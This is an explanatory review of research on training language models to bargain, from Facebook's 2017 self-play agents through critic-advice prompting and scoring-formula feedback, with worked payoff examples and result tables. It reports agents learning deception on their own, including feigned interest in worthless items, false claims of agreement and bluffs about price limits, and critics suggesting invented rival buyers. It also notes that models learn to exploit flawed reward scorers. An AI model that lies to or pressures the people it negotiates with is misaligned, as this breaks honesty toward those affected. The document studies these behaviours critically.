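# Training language models to win negotiations: self-play, AI feedback and reinforcement learning

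## Bargaining payoffs and how language models are trained on them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can haggle over a price in ordinary written language. Since 2017 researchers have tried to make them better at it. They let a model bargain many times against a copy of itself, another model or occasionally a person, then use the results to change how it bargains. Success usually means a lower price for a model that buys and a higher one for a model that sells.

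A model that gets a better average price after training may be bargaining harder, but it may also only have stopped agreeing to prices that its instructions told it to refuse, or have learned to lie. To tell which, we need a few terms from the economics of bargaining and some idea of what each training method rewards.

### One sale in numbers

A seller will take no less than $40 for a used bicycle, a buyer will pay at most $100, and they agree on $55. Economists call the two limits reservation prices, and in most experiments each side knows only its own.

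The gap between the limits, $60, is the surplus. Any price between $40 and $100 leaves both people better off than no sale, and the price determines only how they split the $60. At $55 the buyer gains $45 and the seller $15, so the buyer's surplus share is 75% and the seller's 25%.

Suppose the same buyer and seller negotiate this sale ten times, agreeing on $55 in eight and failing to agree in two. The deal rate is 80%. The buyer's surplus share is still 75%, because it counts only completed deals. The payoff counts each failure as zero, so the buyer averages $36 and the seller $12. Their joint welfare is the sum, $48, compared with $60 if all ten negotiations had ended in agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, rank negotiators by multiplying surplus share by deal rate. Here the buyer scores 75% times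 80%, or 60% of the surplus, which is the same $36.

The seller's minimum price can also be higher than the buyer's maximum. If the seller needs $100 and the buyer has only $40, any price loses money for at least one of them. The right move is to walk away, so a high deal rate in such cases is a sign of failure.

### Where a rise in payoff can come from

Suppose a model plays the buyer in 100 negotiations with the original limits. Before training, it closes 60 deals at $70, fails to agree in 30, and pays $130 in the other ten, which is $30 more than its own limit. Bergemann and colleagues list this last error among the known failures of general-purpose models. The buyer's average payoff is $15, because it gains $30 in 60 negotiations, loses $30 in ten, and gets nothing in the rest. Three different changes would each raise that average to $18.

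| | Deal rate | Buyer's share, deals within both limits | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 50% | $15 | $27 | $42 |
| Ten failed negotiations become deals at $70 | 80% | 50% | $18 | $30 | $48 |
| The 60 ordinary deals close at $65 | 70% | 58% | $18 | $24 | $42 |
| The ten overpriced deals become walk-aways | 60% | 50% | $18 | $18 | $36 |

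Only the buyer that closes at $65 gets better terms from the seller. The extra deals at $70 also raise the seller's payoff. Refusing the overpriced deals lowers the seller's average payoff by $9. It also lowers joint welfare, even though the buyer is following its instructions, because those ten sales would have moved the bicycle to someone who valued it more than the seller did.

Scoring rules can hide or inflate these changes. If a study scores a deal beyond the model's own limit as zero, the same as no deal, the buyer's payoff before training is $18, and refusing the overpriced deals appears to gain nothing. If a study averages the surplus share over every deal, the ten bad ones pull the buyer's share down to 36%, and refusing them raises it to 50% even though the buyer gets no better offers. Bergemann and colleagues exclude such deals when they compute the share, but their training reward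 gives zero for the outcome whether the model breaks its limit or walks away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives a model a negative reward when it trades past its limit.

### The even split as a benchmark

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people could expect from a bargain if they were equally skilled and each fully knew the other's preferences. He required that no other available agreement be better for both, that a symmetrical situation lead to a symmetrical agreement, and that removing agreements the two would not have chosen leave the answer unchanged. Only the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains meets these conditions. When both sides measure their gains in money, it gives them equal profits. For the bicycle, this Nash bargaining solution is $70, where the product is 30 × 30 = 900; at $55 it is 45 × 15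 = 675. Bargainers who don't know each other's limits can't be expected to settle at the midpoint every time, but experimenters can use it as a fixed reference to measure how far a price favours one side.

Hidden limits also prevent some deals that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when each side's valuation is private and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can bring about every such deal.

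### Advice, selected transcripts and rewards

The lightest training method changes only the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. After a negotiation, a second model reads the transcript and writes suggestions, a form of AI feedback. The experimenter adds the transcript and suggestions to the prompt and runs the negotiation again. If this added text is removed, the model bargains as it did before. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the model's existing grasp of strategy limits how much such methods can gain.

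Fine-tuning on selected transcripts changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The model plays many negotiations, often against a copy of itself (self-play). A program sorts the transcripts by payoff and keeps the best, and training on these makes the model more likely to write what the successful negotiator wrote. The transcripts can also come from a stronger model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, compares several versions of this method and identifies a weakness in it, which is that training reinforces everything that passes the filter equally and does not penalise what fails. A buyer's deals at $45 and $60 would count the same if both were kept. In the mathematics experiments, training on fresh samples from the model as it improved gave clearly better results than training on samples from the starting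 model, and the difference emerged late in training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the failures. The model negotiates, a program gives the result a numerical reward, and an update makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward is verifiable if the program can compute it from the recorded outcome without a person's or model's judgment. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model this way on mathematics and code, where a rule can check the answer. The company did not use a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such scorers during large-scale training.

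A deal price is just as easy to check if the record shows which number was an offer. In free conversation, "$60" may be a bid, a guess or a remark about the market, so Bergemann and colleagues have their models submit binding offers through one command and send messages through another.

### GRPO with four negotiations

Both of these 2026 bargaining studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. For example, a model might play the bicycle buyer four times with the same limits and counterpart. Its reward each time is its surplus share, or zero if there is no deal.

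| Outcome | Reward | Reward minus group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $55 | 0.75 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
| Deal at $70 | 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| Deal at $85 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| No deal | 0 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the four rewards spread, is about 0.28. Subtracting the average from a reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantage:

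advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update then makes the text that the model wrote in the $55 and $70 negotiations more likely and the text from the other two less likely, with a stronger effect where the advantage is larger. To keep the change small, the training method limits how much the update can gain from shifting the probability of any single token (a word or piece of a word) and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself. In their bargaining experiments, Bergemann and colleagues use larger groups of 8 negotiations, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues use groups of 16.

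An outcome's advantage depends on the rest of its group. The $85 deal has a negative advantage here, although it left the buyer $15 better off. Had the other three negotiations failed, the same deal would have been the best of the four, with an advantage of +1.73. A model that rarely reaches agreement therefore learns mostly to close deals at first, and the price matters more once most attempts succeed. If all four negotiations earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about price from the group. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular problem for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

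In this basic form, every token the model wrote in one negotiation gets the same advantage. The greeting in the $55 transcript gets as much credit as the opening bid, and so does a made-up story about a cheaper bicycle down the road. The reward does not show which of them brought the price down.

Training against a fixed counterpart, a model that stays the same while the other learns, keeps the task stable, so an offer that worked early in training should work about as well later. Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed counterpart partly for that reason and partly because two models learning together can settle into habits that work only with each other. The risk of using a fixed counterpart is that the trained model learns the weaknesses of that particular opponent.

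### Behaviours that could raise the payoff

At least six kinds of behaviour could explain a higher payoff. Some are detectable from the offers and acceptances alone, but detecting others requires reading the messages.

- Rule-following is the simplest to check. The experimenter counts how often the model accepts a price beyond its own limit, before and after training. Cases in which no price suits both sides are the most telling, since any deal there breaks somebody's limit.

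- Anchoring means opening with an extreme offer in order to pull later offers towards it. For a seller, Bergemann and colleagues divide the opening price by the seller's limit, so asking $120 for the bicycle scores 3. For a buyer, one of their measures is the fraction of its limit that the first bid holds back: 75% for a bid of $25. These ratios show that a model opens aggressively. To show that the opening caused the better price, an experimenter would have to set the first offer by hand, leave the rest to the model and compare the results.

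- Slow concession shows in the steps between offers. A buyer with a $100 limit who moves from $40 to $55 has given up $15 of the $60 it had left, or a quarter. If that fraction shrinks after training while opening offers stay put, the model has learned to hold firm. The number of rounds before the negotiation ends is a second sign, though a rough one, because stubborn bargainers also run out of time.

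- Pressure is language or firmness meant to make the counterpart concede, such as a claimed final offer. The transcript shows how often a model makes such claims and whether it later improves on an offer it had called final. A replay with the same offers and the messages removed would test whether the words had any effect on the price.

- Misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement about one's own limit, interests or alternatives. A high asking price does not qualify, but "I can't go below $60" does when the limit is $40. The experimenter set the limits and can compare the claim with the truth. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give this job to another model, which sees the conversation and both true limits and rates honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness even against the speaker's own interest. Withholding information without lying scores 2. If honesty falls as the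 payoff rises, the two may still have separate causes, so a careful test would also rerun the negotiations with the false claims taken out.

- A threat is a declared intention to make the counterpart worse off unless it concedes, for instance by posting a damaging review. Saying "then I'll buy elsewhere" is only an announcement of walking away. Nash set threats aside in 1950 by assuming that neither side could affect the other's well-being without its consent, and simple price games build in much the same assumption. In the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues a model can make an offer, answer one, send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit, and none of these commands can leave the counterpart worse off than having no sale. A search of the messages would catch threatening talk. Finding out whether training makes a model carry out threats takes a game with a harmful action in it, preferably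 one that also costs the model something to use.

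## The 2017 Facebook experiment: self-play with small dialogue models

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, taught small neural networks at Facebook's AI laboratory to negotiate in English, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The agents trained with reinforcement learning scored far more points against a simulated negotiator than those trained only by imitation. Against people, they got better terms in the deals they closed but closed fewer deals.

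### Dividing books, hats and balls

In the game, two players see the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each player has private point values for the objects, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. Every object has value to at least one player and some have value to both, so they can't both score 10. The players chat in free text, then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

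One scenario in the paper has four books, two hats and a ball. The first player values each hat at 5 points and everything else at zero. The second values each book at 1 point, and each hat and the ball at 2 points. If they take one hat each and the second player gets the rest, they score 5 and 8. If the first player takes both hats and the second gets the rest, they score 10 and 6, three points more in total. The bicycle sale had a fixed $60 to divide, but these players can also increase the total by giving each object to whoever values it more.

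The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play the game in pairs. They collected 5,808 dialogues, of which 80% ended in agreement.

### Imitation, reinforcement and planning

The first agent was a recurrent neural network, which reads and writes text one word at a time. It learned only to imitate people, by predicting what they wrote in these dialogues given one player's point values. A separate part of the network read the finished conversation and entered the split. The agent wrote fluently but compromised too easily.

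For RL, the researchers made this network negotiate with a fixed copy of itself over 4,086 simulated conversations. After each one, the update made the agent's words more likely if its score beat the running average of earlier scores, and less likely if it fell short:

weight of a word = 0.95^(words remaining) × (score − running average)

Later words therefore had more weight. A word 20 places before the end had about 36% as much weight as the last word. As in GRPO, the reward could not be traced to a particular message.

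The researchers also tried planning, which does not change the model's weights. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages. For each draft, it simulated the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' messages, and averaged its final scores. It then sent the draft with the highest average. Lewis and colleagues call these simulations dialogue rollouts.

The researchers tested four versions of the agent on scenarios kept out of training. The human counterparts believed they were chatting with other people. The table lists the agent's points before the counterpart's.

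| Agent | Counterpart | Deal rate | Points per completed deal | Payoff | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation model | 87.9% | 6.2 / 6.2 | 5.4 / 5.5 | 10.9 |
| RL | Imitation model | 89.9% | 7.9 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 4.2 | 11.3 |
| Planning | Imitation model | 92.9% | 7.9 / 5.5 | 7.3 / 5.1 | 12.4 |
| RL and planning | Imitation model | 94.4% | 8.8 / 4.5 | 8.3 / 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Imitation | People | 76.5% | 6.2 / 7.6 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 10.5 |
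| RL | People | 67.3% | 6.4 / 7.5 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Planning | People | 72.1% | 7.1 / 7.4 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 10.6 |
| RL and planning | People | 57.2% | 8.0 / 7.1 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 8.8 |

RL and planning together raised the agent's payoff against the imitation model from 5.4 to 8.3. Most of the increase came from the counterpart's share. In completed deals, the agent gained 2.6 points and the counterpart lost 1.7. The remaining 0.9 came from splits that better matched the objects to the two sides' values.

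Against people, the same agent won 8.0 points per completed deal, compared with 6.2 for plain imitation, but more than four in ten of its negotiations failed. Its payoff was therefore 4.6, about the same as imitation's 4.7, and the people it faced did worse than those who faced the imitation agent. RL without planning had a payoff of 4.3. Lewis and colleagues write that their goal-driven agents also beat imitation when playing against people. They did in points per completed deal, but only the agent that planned without RL had a higher payoff. The paper gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise. The points per completed deal may also be misleading, because the negotiations that still succeeded may have been those in which the two players wanted different things.

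Facebook announced that its best agent matched human negotiators. The agent scored slightly more than the people it negotiated with, 4.6 to 4.2, but both scores are low because so many negotiations failed.

### Holding firm against a soft counterpart

In dialogues with people, the agent with RL and planning averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues found that their goal-driven agents often just rephrased the same demand each turn. The imitation model tended to give in to this, but people often preferred scoring zero points to giving in. The agent could not learn this because it trained against the imitation model and planned with simulated replies of the same kind.

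Two of the researchers, Yarats and Lewis (2017), later measured the repetition in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. When they trained an agent roughly as before, they found an identical message repeated in 12% of dialogues. They call repeating a demand until the other side accepts an "extortion tactic". The tactic applies pressure but is hardly a threat, because the worst either player can do to the other is refuse a deal. In their new test with people, the earlier RL method did raise the average score, from 5.30 to 6.01. They report no deal rates for that test, so it is unclear whether the agent had become better at reaching agreement.

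### Feigned interest in worthless books

The best-known finding concerns deception. In the scenario with the four books, only the hats earned points for the agent with RL and planning. It opened with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then wrote, "I need the hats and you can have the rest," and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

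Lewis and colleagues interpret the agent's opening request as feigned interest. The agent asked for four books that were worth nothing to it, so giving them up later looked like a concession. The researchers conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

The transcript supports a weaker claim. The agent never said that it valued the books. It demanded nearly everything and then settled for what it needed, which could equally be anchoring. The only clearly false statement came from the human, for whom the ball was worth 2 points. The exchange also doesn't show that the opening demand helped, since the human might have accepted the second offer had it come first.

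Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this behaviour but give no count. They do not compare how often the imitation agent or the human players did the same, or attribute any of the rise in payoff to it. The comparison matters because the agents could have learned the tactic by imitating people. Facebook's announcement describes it as something "that people use regularly", although the paper describes the people in its data as generally honest. Lewis and colleagues explain that planning could favour deception because it can select a misleading message that the network would seldom write by itself, if the simulated continuations score well. To test this, they could have counted demands for worthless objects in all four versions, then blocked such demands and measured the payoff again.

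They describe another misleading behavior that frustrated human players, in which the agent began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed different terms. In the human dialogues, these words usually came near the end and were seldom followed by more bargaining, so simulations built on those dialogues would tend to predict acceptance. Yarats and Lewis later saw agents present a new proposal as already agreed only when the agents used planning.

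Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later measured deception in this game for *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They scored how far eight large language models moved a listener's beliefs away from the truth. When the models were not instructed to deceive, their average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the English broke down

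In some early runs the researchers updated both negotiators, and the pair drifted away from normal English. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) prints a sample in which one program writes "i can i i everything else" and the other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", followed by many more repetitions of "to me".

The reward depended only on the final split. Suppose one agent happens to write "ball ball ball" and the other responds by leaving it three balls. If the deal scores well for both, the updates make both behaviours more likely, and nothing pulls either agent back towards English.

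Lewis and colleagues limited the drift from human English in two ways. They froze the counterpart, so that messages had to work on a network trained on human English. Because a frozen network can still respond favourably to gibberish it has never seen, they also made one update on the human dialogues after every four RL updates. Some drift remained. The RL agent's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages, though part of that rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

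Under constraints of this kind, a model's sentences can stay grammatical while its words lose their meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that, in a translation game, rewarding likely-sounding sentences reduced the drift but did not keep the words tied to what they stood for. Drift has returned in current large models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes it to rewards that depend only on a model's final answer, not on the reasoning text before it.

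In the summer of 2017, The Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). But Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team had stopped some runs and changed the training because it wanted programs that could talk to people.

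The claim that the agents had invented a language was also exaggerated. Lewis spoke of a simple language, and Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, suggested that repeating a word could stand for a quantity. A Facebook spokesperson told Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic that such exchanges sometimes ended in deals, so the strings may have carried some information. But that doesn't show that they had a vocabulary or a grammar, and the linguist Mark Liberman doubted that the output resembled a new human language. In the published tests with humans, the agents wrote ordinary English, and few of the people seemed to notice that they were talking to a machine.

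### Separating the move from the wording

Because a single network chose both the terms and the wording, an update that rewarded a good demand could also make the wording worse. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) split the job into three parts. A parser reduced each incoming message to a simple move, so that "How about 150?" became propose(150). A manager, the only part that RL changed, chose the next move, and a generator found a fitting sentence from human dialogues.

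The researchers tested this method on the Facebook game and on a new task, haggling over real Craigslist listings, for which they collected 6,682 human dialogues. They compared the method with a network that chose every word itself. When reinforcement learning was used to maximise payoff, each agent trained against a fixed imitation model and received −1 for failing to agree. People then chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human the agents' behaviour seemed.

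| Task | What the agent chooses | Human-likeness before and after RL | Deal rate before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | Words | 3.0 → 1.7 | 75% → 31% |
| Craigslist | Moves | 3.3 → 2.8 | 84% → 22% |
| Books, hats and balls | Words | 3.8 → 1.7 | 70% → 33% |
| Books, hats and balls | Moves | 3.2 → 2.8 | 67% → 38% |

The word-level Craigslist agent became repetitive, with three sentences making up 82% of its output. He et al. had left out Facebook's updates on human dialogues and its planning, so this was a harsher test of word-level RL than the 2017 experiment. An agent that chose moves instead of words kept its language much more intact, but the training did not make it better at negotiating with people. It learned to insist on its offer because the simulated counterpart usually gave in after a few turns. In the Facebook game, its average score with people fell from 5.2 points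 to 3.3.

He et al. got better results with an agent that learned which moves to make but set the terms by hand-written rules, conceding a little when the two sides disagreed. In the Facebook game, this agent averaged 5.2 points, reached a deal in 72% of its negotiations and scored 4.2 for human-likeness, close to the 4.6 that people received.

Large pretrained models have since replaced these systems. The 2017 networks learned English from a few thousand dialogues about books, hats and balls, while a pretrained model already writes fluently before it begins to bargain. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the same game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter bargaining agent.

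## Advice from a critic model between rounds of haggling

*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested the lightest of the training methods, adding a critic's advice to the prompt, on chatbots haggling over the price of a balloon. Sellers got higher prices when advised, and stronger models paid less when advised as buyers, but more negotiations ended without a deal.

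The researchers took the idea from AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. They changed the model's prompt instead of training its weights because reinforcement learning on large models was too expensive for them and companies often kept the weights private.

### The balloon game

Each round went through four steps.

1. The seller opens with a fixed line offering a good balloon for $20. The buyer's first line is also fixed, and asks whether the seller would take $10. After that both models write freely, and a sensible deal falls somewhere between the two prices.
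2. A moderator model reads the latest messages and decides whether the players have a deal, have failed to agree or are still talking.
3. When the negotiation ends, the critic reads the advised player's transcripts and all earlier advice, then writes three suggestions for getting a better price.
4. The advised player starts again with the transcripts and suggestions in its prompt. The other player starts again with no memory of earlier rounds.

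The counterpart was always OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the critic was always the same model as the player it advised. So only the games with GPT-3.5 Turbo on both sides were strictly self-play, although the paper's title uses the term.

The seller had instructions to aim for a high price and the buyer for a low one, but the paper describes no reservation price for either. It therefore measures success by the deal price, which isn't enough to calculate each side's share of the surplus.

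### Better prices, fewer deals

For three of the sellers, Fu and colleagues compared the critic's advice with ten suggestions they wrote themselves, of which they gave the seller three at random. The table shows average deal prices over 500 games.

| Seller | Before advice | After random human advice | After the critic's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
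| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for these gains. The rises for Claude Instant and GPT-3.5 Turbo are $1.24 and $0.77 here, but $1.00 and $1.70 elsewhere in the paper.

The critic's advice lowered the average price buyers paid by $0.20 for Claude Instant, $0.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, $1.20 for Claude 1.3 and $3.00 for GPT-4. Fu and colleagues conclude that it is harder to improve at buying than at selling, at least for weaker models. But every buyer faced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the seller, and it may have been harder to bargain with in that role than as a buyer.

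Two other models did not use the advice. Cohere's Command could not play the game properly. As a seller it turned down $10 and then agreed to $8, and as a buyer it offered $17 after the seller had accepted $15. AI21's Jurassic-2 could bargain, but its critic's suggestions did not change how it played. In the printed example, it lowered its price to $12 and then $11, received three suggestions, and made the same two offers in the next round.

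The researchers then ran 200 games of five rounds each, with new advice after every round. As sellers, all four remaining models got higher prices for at least one round, though Claude Instant stopped improving after the first. As buyers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo kept improving, Claude 1.3 stopped improving after three rounds, and Claude Instant did not improve. GPT-4 had the best combination of price and deal rate.

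Sellers' deal rates fell steadily as their prices rose, and buyers who pushed for lower prices also lost deals. This makes the average price of completed deals a poor measure of how much the critic's advice helped. Suppose a seller closes half its deals at $14 and half at $18. If it starts refusing the $14 deals, its average price rises from $16 to $18 although no buyer is paying more.

Whether the advice raised a seller's payoff depends on what the balloon was worth to the seller. If it had been worth $10 to Claude 1.3, the model's average gain per deal would have risen from $5.40 to $6.98, and losing 23% of its deals would have cancelled the benefit. If the balloon had been worth nothing to it, losing 9% would have done so. The deal rates are somewhat uncertain because the moderator was worse at recognising failed negotiations than deals. Fu and colleagues revised the moderator's prompt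 until it was right about 90% of the time.

### What the critics recommended

The paper prints several suggestions, some with the reply that followed.

| Kind | Advice | What the player then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Seller: stress a high starting price, then offer slightly less | The balloon is worth $25 but costs only $20 |
| Claimed alternatives | Seller: mention other interested buyers | Not used in the printed game |
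| Flattery | Seller: build rapport and trust | $17 is a special price for valued customers |
| Pressure | Buyer: "flinch" at the seller's counteroffer | Another store sells a similar balloon for $14 |
| Pressure | Buyer: stay silent before answering | The word "pause", then an offer of $13 |
| Misrepresentation | Seller: say how rare and special the balloon is | It is one of a kind, handcrafted by expert artisans |
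| Compromise | Seller: split a small remaining difference | Between $15 and $18, "split the difference" at $16.75 |

Several of these suggestions invite the player to make something up, since the game as described has no rival buyers, second store or artisans. The flinch advice called only for a show of surprise or disappointment, and GPT-4 added the cheaper store on its own. The compromise is also slightly off, since the midpoint between $15 and $18 is $16.50. None of the printed suggestions is a threat, and the strongest is to be willing to walk away. Fu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often each kind occurred, so the examples can't show which tactics were common or which raised the price.

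The models also made false claims without advice. In the longest printed example, a Claude Instant seller that had not yet received any advice called $18 its lowest price, then sold for $16. In the next round it bluffed about its limit again, saying that $15 would not cover its costs and that $17 was the least it could charge, but this time it held firm and got $17.

### Was it the tactic or the target?

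In that example, the seller's prompt included the transcript of an earlier negotiation in which the buyer paid $16, along with the three suggestions and a promise, written as if by the seller, to get more than $16 this time. A seller told to beat $16 might hold out for $17 regardless of what it says about craftsmanship.

Fu and colleagues picked the human suggestions at random, without regard to the game just played, and these worked about as well as the critic's. This suggests that reading the transcript did little to improve the critic's advice. It doesn't show that the tactics worked, because the seller also replayed the game after receiving human suggestions, and the replay alone could have helped.

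A proper control would run the second round in four versions: with the transcript alone, with the transcript and a target price, with the transcript and the suggestions, and with all three. If the target price worked as well without the suggestions, the suggested tactics would not explain the improvement. Fu and colleagues instead compare the models' messages. Both GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote longer messages after advice, but GPT-4 used fewer words than Claude 1.3 and got better results, which they take as evidence that its wording was more strategic. The two models differ in many other ways, however, which could also explain GPT-4's better results.

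*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the transcript-only version. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times with past negotiations in the prompt. Across 49 pairings of prompt styles, results in the last five negotiations were mostly no better than in the first five. Both copies could remember earlier rounds, whereas Fu's counterpart could not. Some of the 2023 gains may have depended on a buyer that couldn't learn from a bluff repeated over five rounds.

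Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model plan with simulated replies, much as Facebook's agents did in 2017. The Liu team's agent also beat opponents that used Fu's method.

The critic's advice helped less in a more varied task. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) tried it on 188 cases from the Craigslist bargaining data, with GPT-3.5 Turbo on both sides and at most eight turns. As in the balloon game, the advised buyer got better terms but closed fewer deals. Its deal rate fell from 38.3% to 36.2%, a difference of four deals. Its average score rose from 0.159 to 0.188, where the score is how far the price moved from the seller's target towards the buyer's, and failed negotiations count as zero. This implies that in completed deals, the price moved about 52% of the way to the buyer's target with advice, compared with 41%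 without it.

The paper's explanation is that advice about a whole dialogue can't adjust to what happens in the middle of one. A rival method that consulted an expert model during the conversation reached 45.2% and 0.261. As a baseline, *METRO* (2026) uses a version of Fu's method in which the coach reads the unfinished conversation and the buyer must use its advice in the next reply. *TradeWar* (2026) still gives advice between negotiations but bases it on what happened after the deal. If a partner fails to deliver, the agent lowers its rating of that partner and plans for alternatives.

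### A scoring formula instead of a critic

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, replaced the critic with a formula in the buyer's prompt:

score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × discount + 1.10 × match

The discount is how far the buyer lowers the price from the seller's opening price towards the seller's cost. The match is how closely the item resembles the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 when only one item is for sale. The researchers derived the weights from people's choices between pairs of negotiation transcripts.

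The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it is prompted to assume one "as low as realistically possible" while keeping the negotiation going. One buyer started by assuming $300 and raised its guess to $350 when the seller conceded little. The buyer uses these guesses to score its own plans, a process Oh and colleagues call feedback, but nobody tells it how well it actually did.

The formula also gives a lot of credit for buying anything at all. For example, if a camera costs the seller $400, the opening price is $550, and the buyer can pay up to $500, a deal at $450 scores 2.20. A deal at $500 gives the buyer no surplus but still scores 1.40, while no deal scores zero.

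With one product for sale and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller, the formula raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.12 to 1.61 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 1.03 to 1.47. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already the best buyer, improved only from 1.71 to 1.76. GPT-4o's deal rate also rose, by a reported 19.3%, so part of its higher score came from having fewer failed deals, which score zero.

It is unclear whether the formula helped or hurt GPT-4o-mini. The model scored 1.45 with the formula (higher is better), but the paper gives its score without the formula as 1.39 in one place and 1.71 in another.

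Oh and colleagues also tested a short prompt with no formula, asking buyers to consider the seller's likely cost, how flexible the seller seemed and how their next offer might affect that flexibility. GPT-4o scored 1.64 with this prompt and 1.61 with the formula, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.83 and 1.76. The short prompt was also slightly ahead when several products were for sale. Since it didn't include an instruction to assume a low cost, the gain can't come only from telling buyers to aim lower. Having buyers think about the seller seems to have been enough, although Gemini wrote the short prompt after seeing dialogues produced with the formula.

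### The same formula with newer models

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, reports prices and payoffs as well as scores. The buyers below negotiated for one product at a time with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. The plain prompt asks the buyer to reason before acting. The fixed schedule raises the buyer's offers evenly from half the budget to the full amount, whatever the seller does.

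| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Average deal price | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Plain prompt | 99.6% | $278.6 | $22.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Formula | 99.1% | $270.1 | $30.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule | 50.4% | $184.7 | $25.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain prompt | 100% | $286.7 | $14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Formula | 99.8% | $276.9 | $24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed schedule | 12.2% | $176.3 | $6.3 |
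| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain prompt | 99.8% | $295.0 | $6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula | 99.8% | $281.5 | $19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule | 67.1% | $218.0 | $40.6 |

These buyers already closed nearly every deal, so the formula helped almost entirely by lowering prices. The available surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost, averages about $77 in the 2025 product list. As a share of that average, the formula raised GPT-5.1's payoff from 29% to 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8% to 26%.

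The fixed schedule earned Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice as much as the formula, even though a third of the negotiations failed. The schedule's opening bid of half the budget was below the seller's cost for every product on that list, and its later offers did not depend on anything the seller wrote. For this buyer, a low opening bid and slow, mechanical concessions earned more than reasoning about the seller. DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly with the same schedule because almost nine in ten of its negotiations ended without a deal.

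The formula did not eliminate bluffing. Oh and colleagues contrast buyers given the plain prompt, who planned to "feign disinterest", with buyers who used the formula to estimate the seller's cost. But one buyer using the formula also planned to make the seller think it might walk away. The instructions in most of their scenarios explicitly allow deception, and the researchers warn that tuning models to succeed under such rules could teach them to lie.

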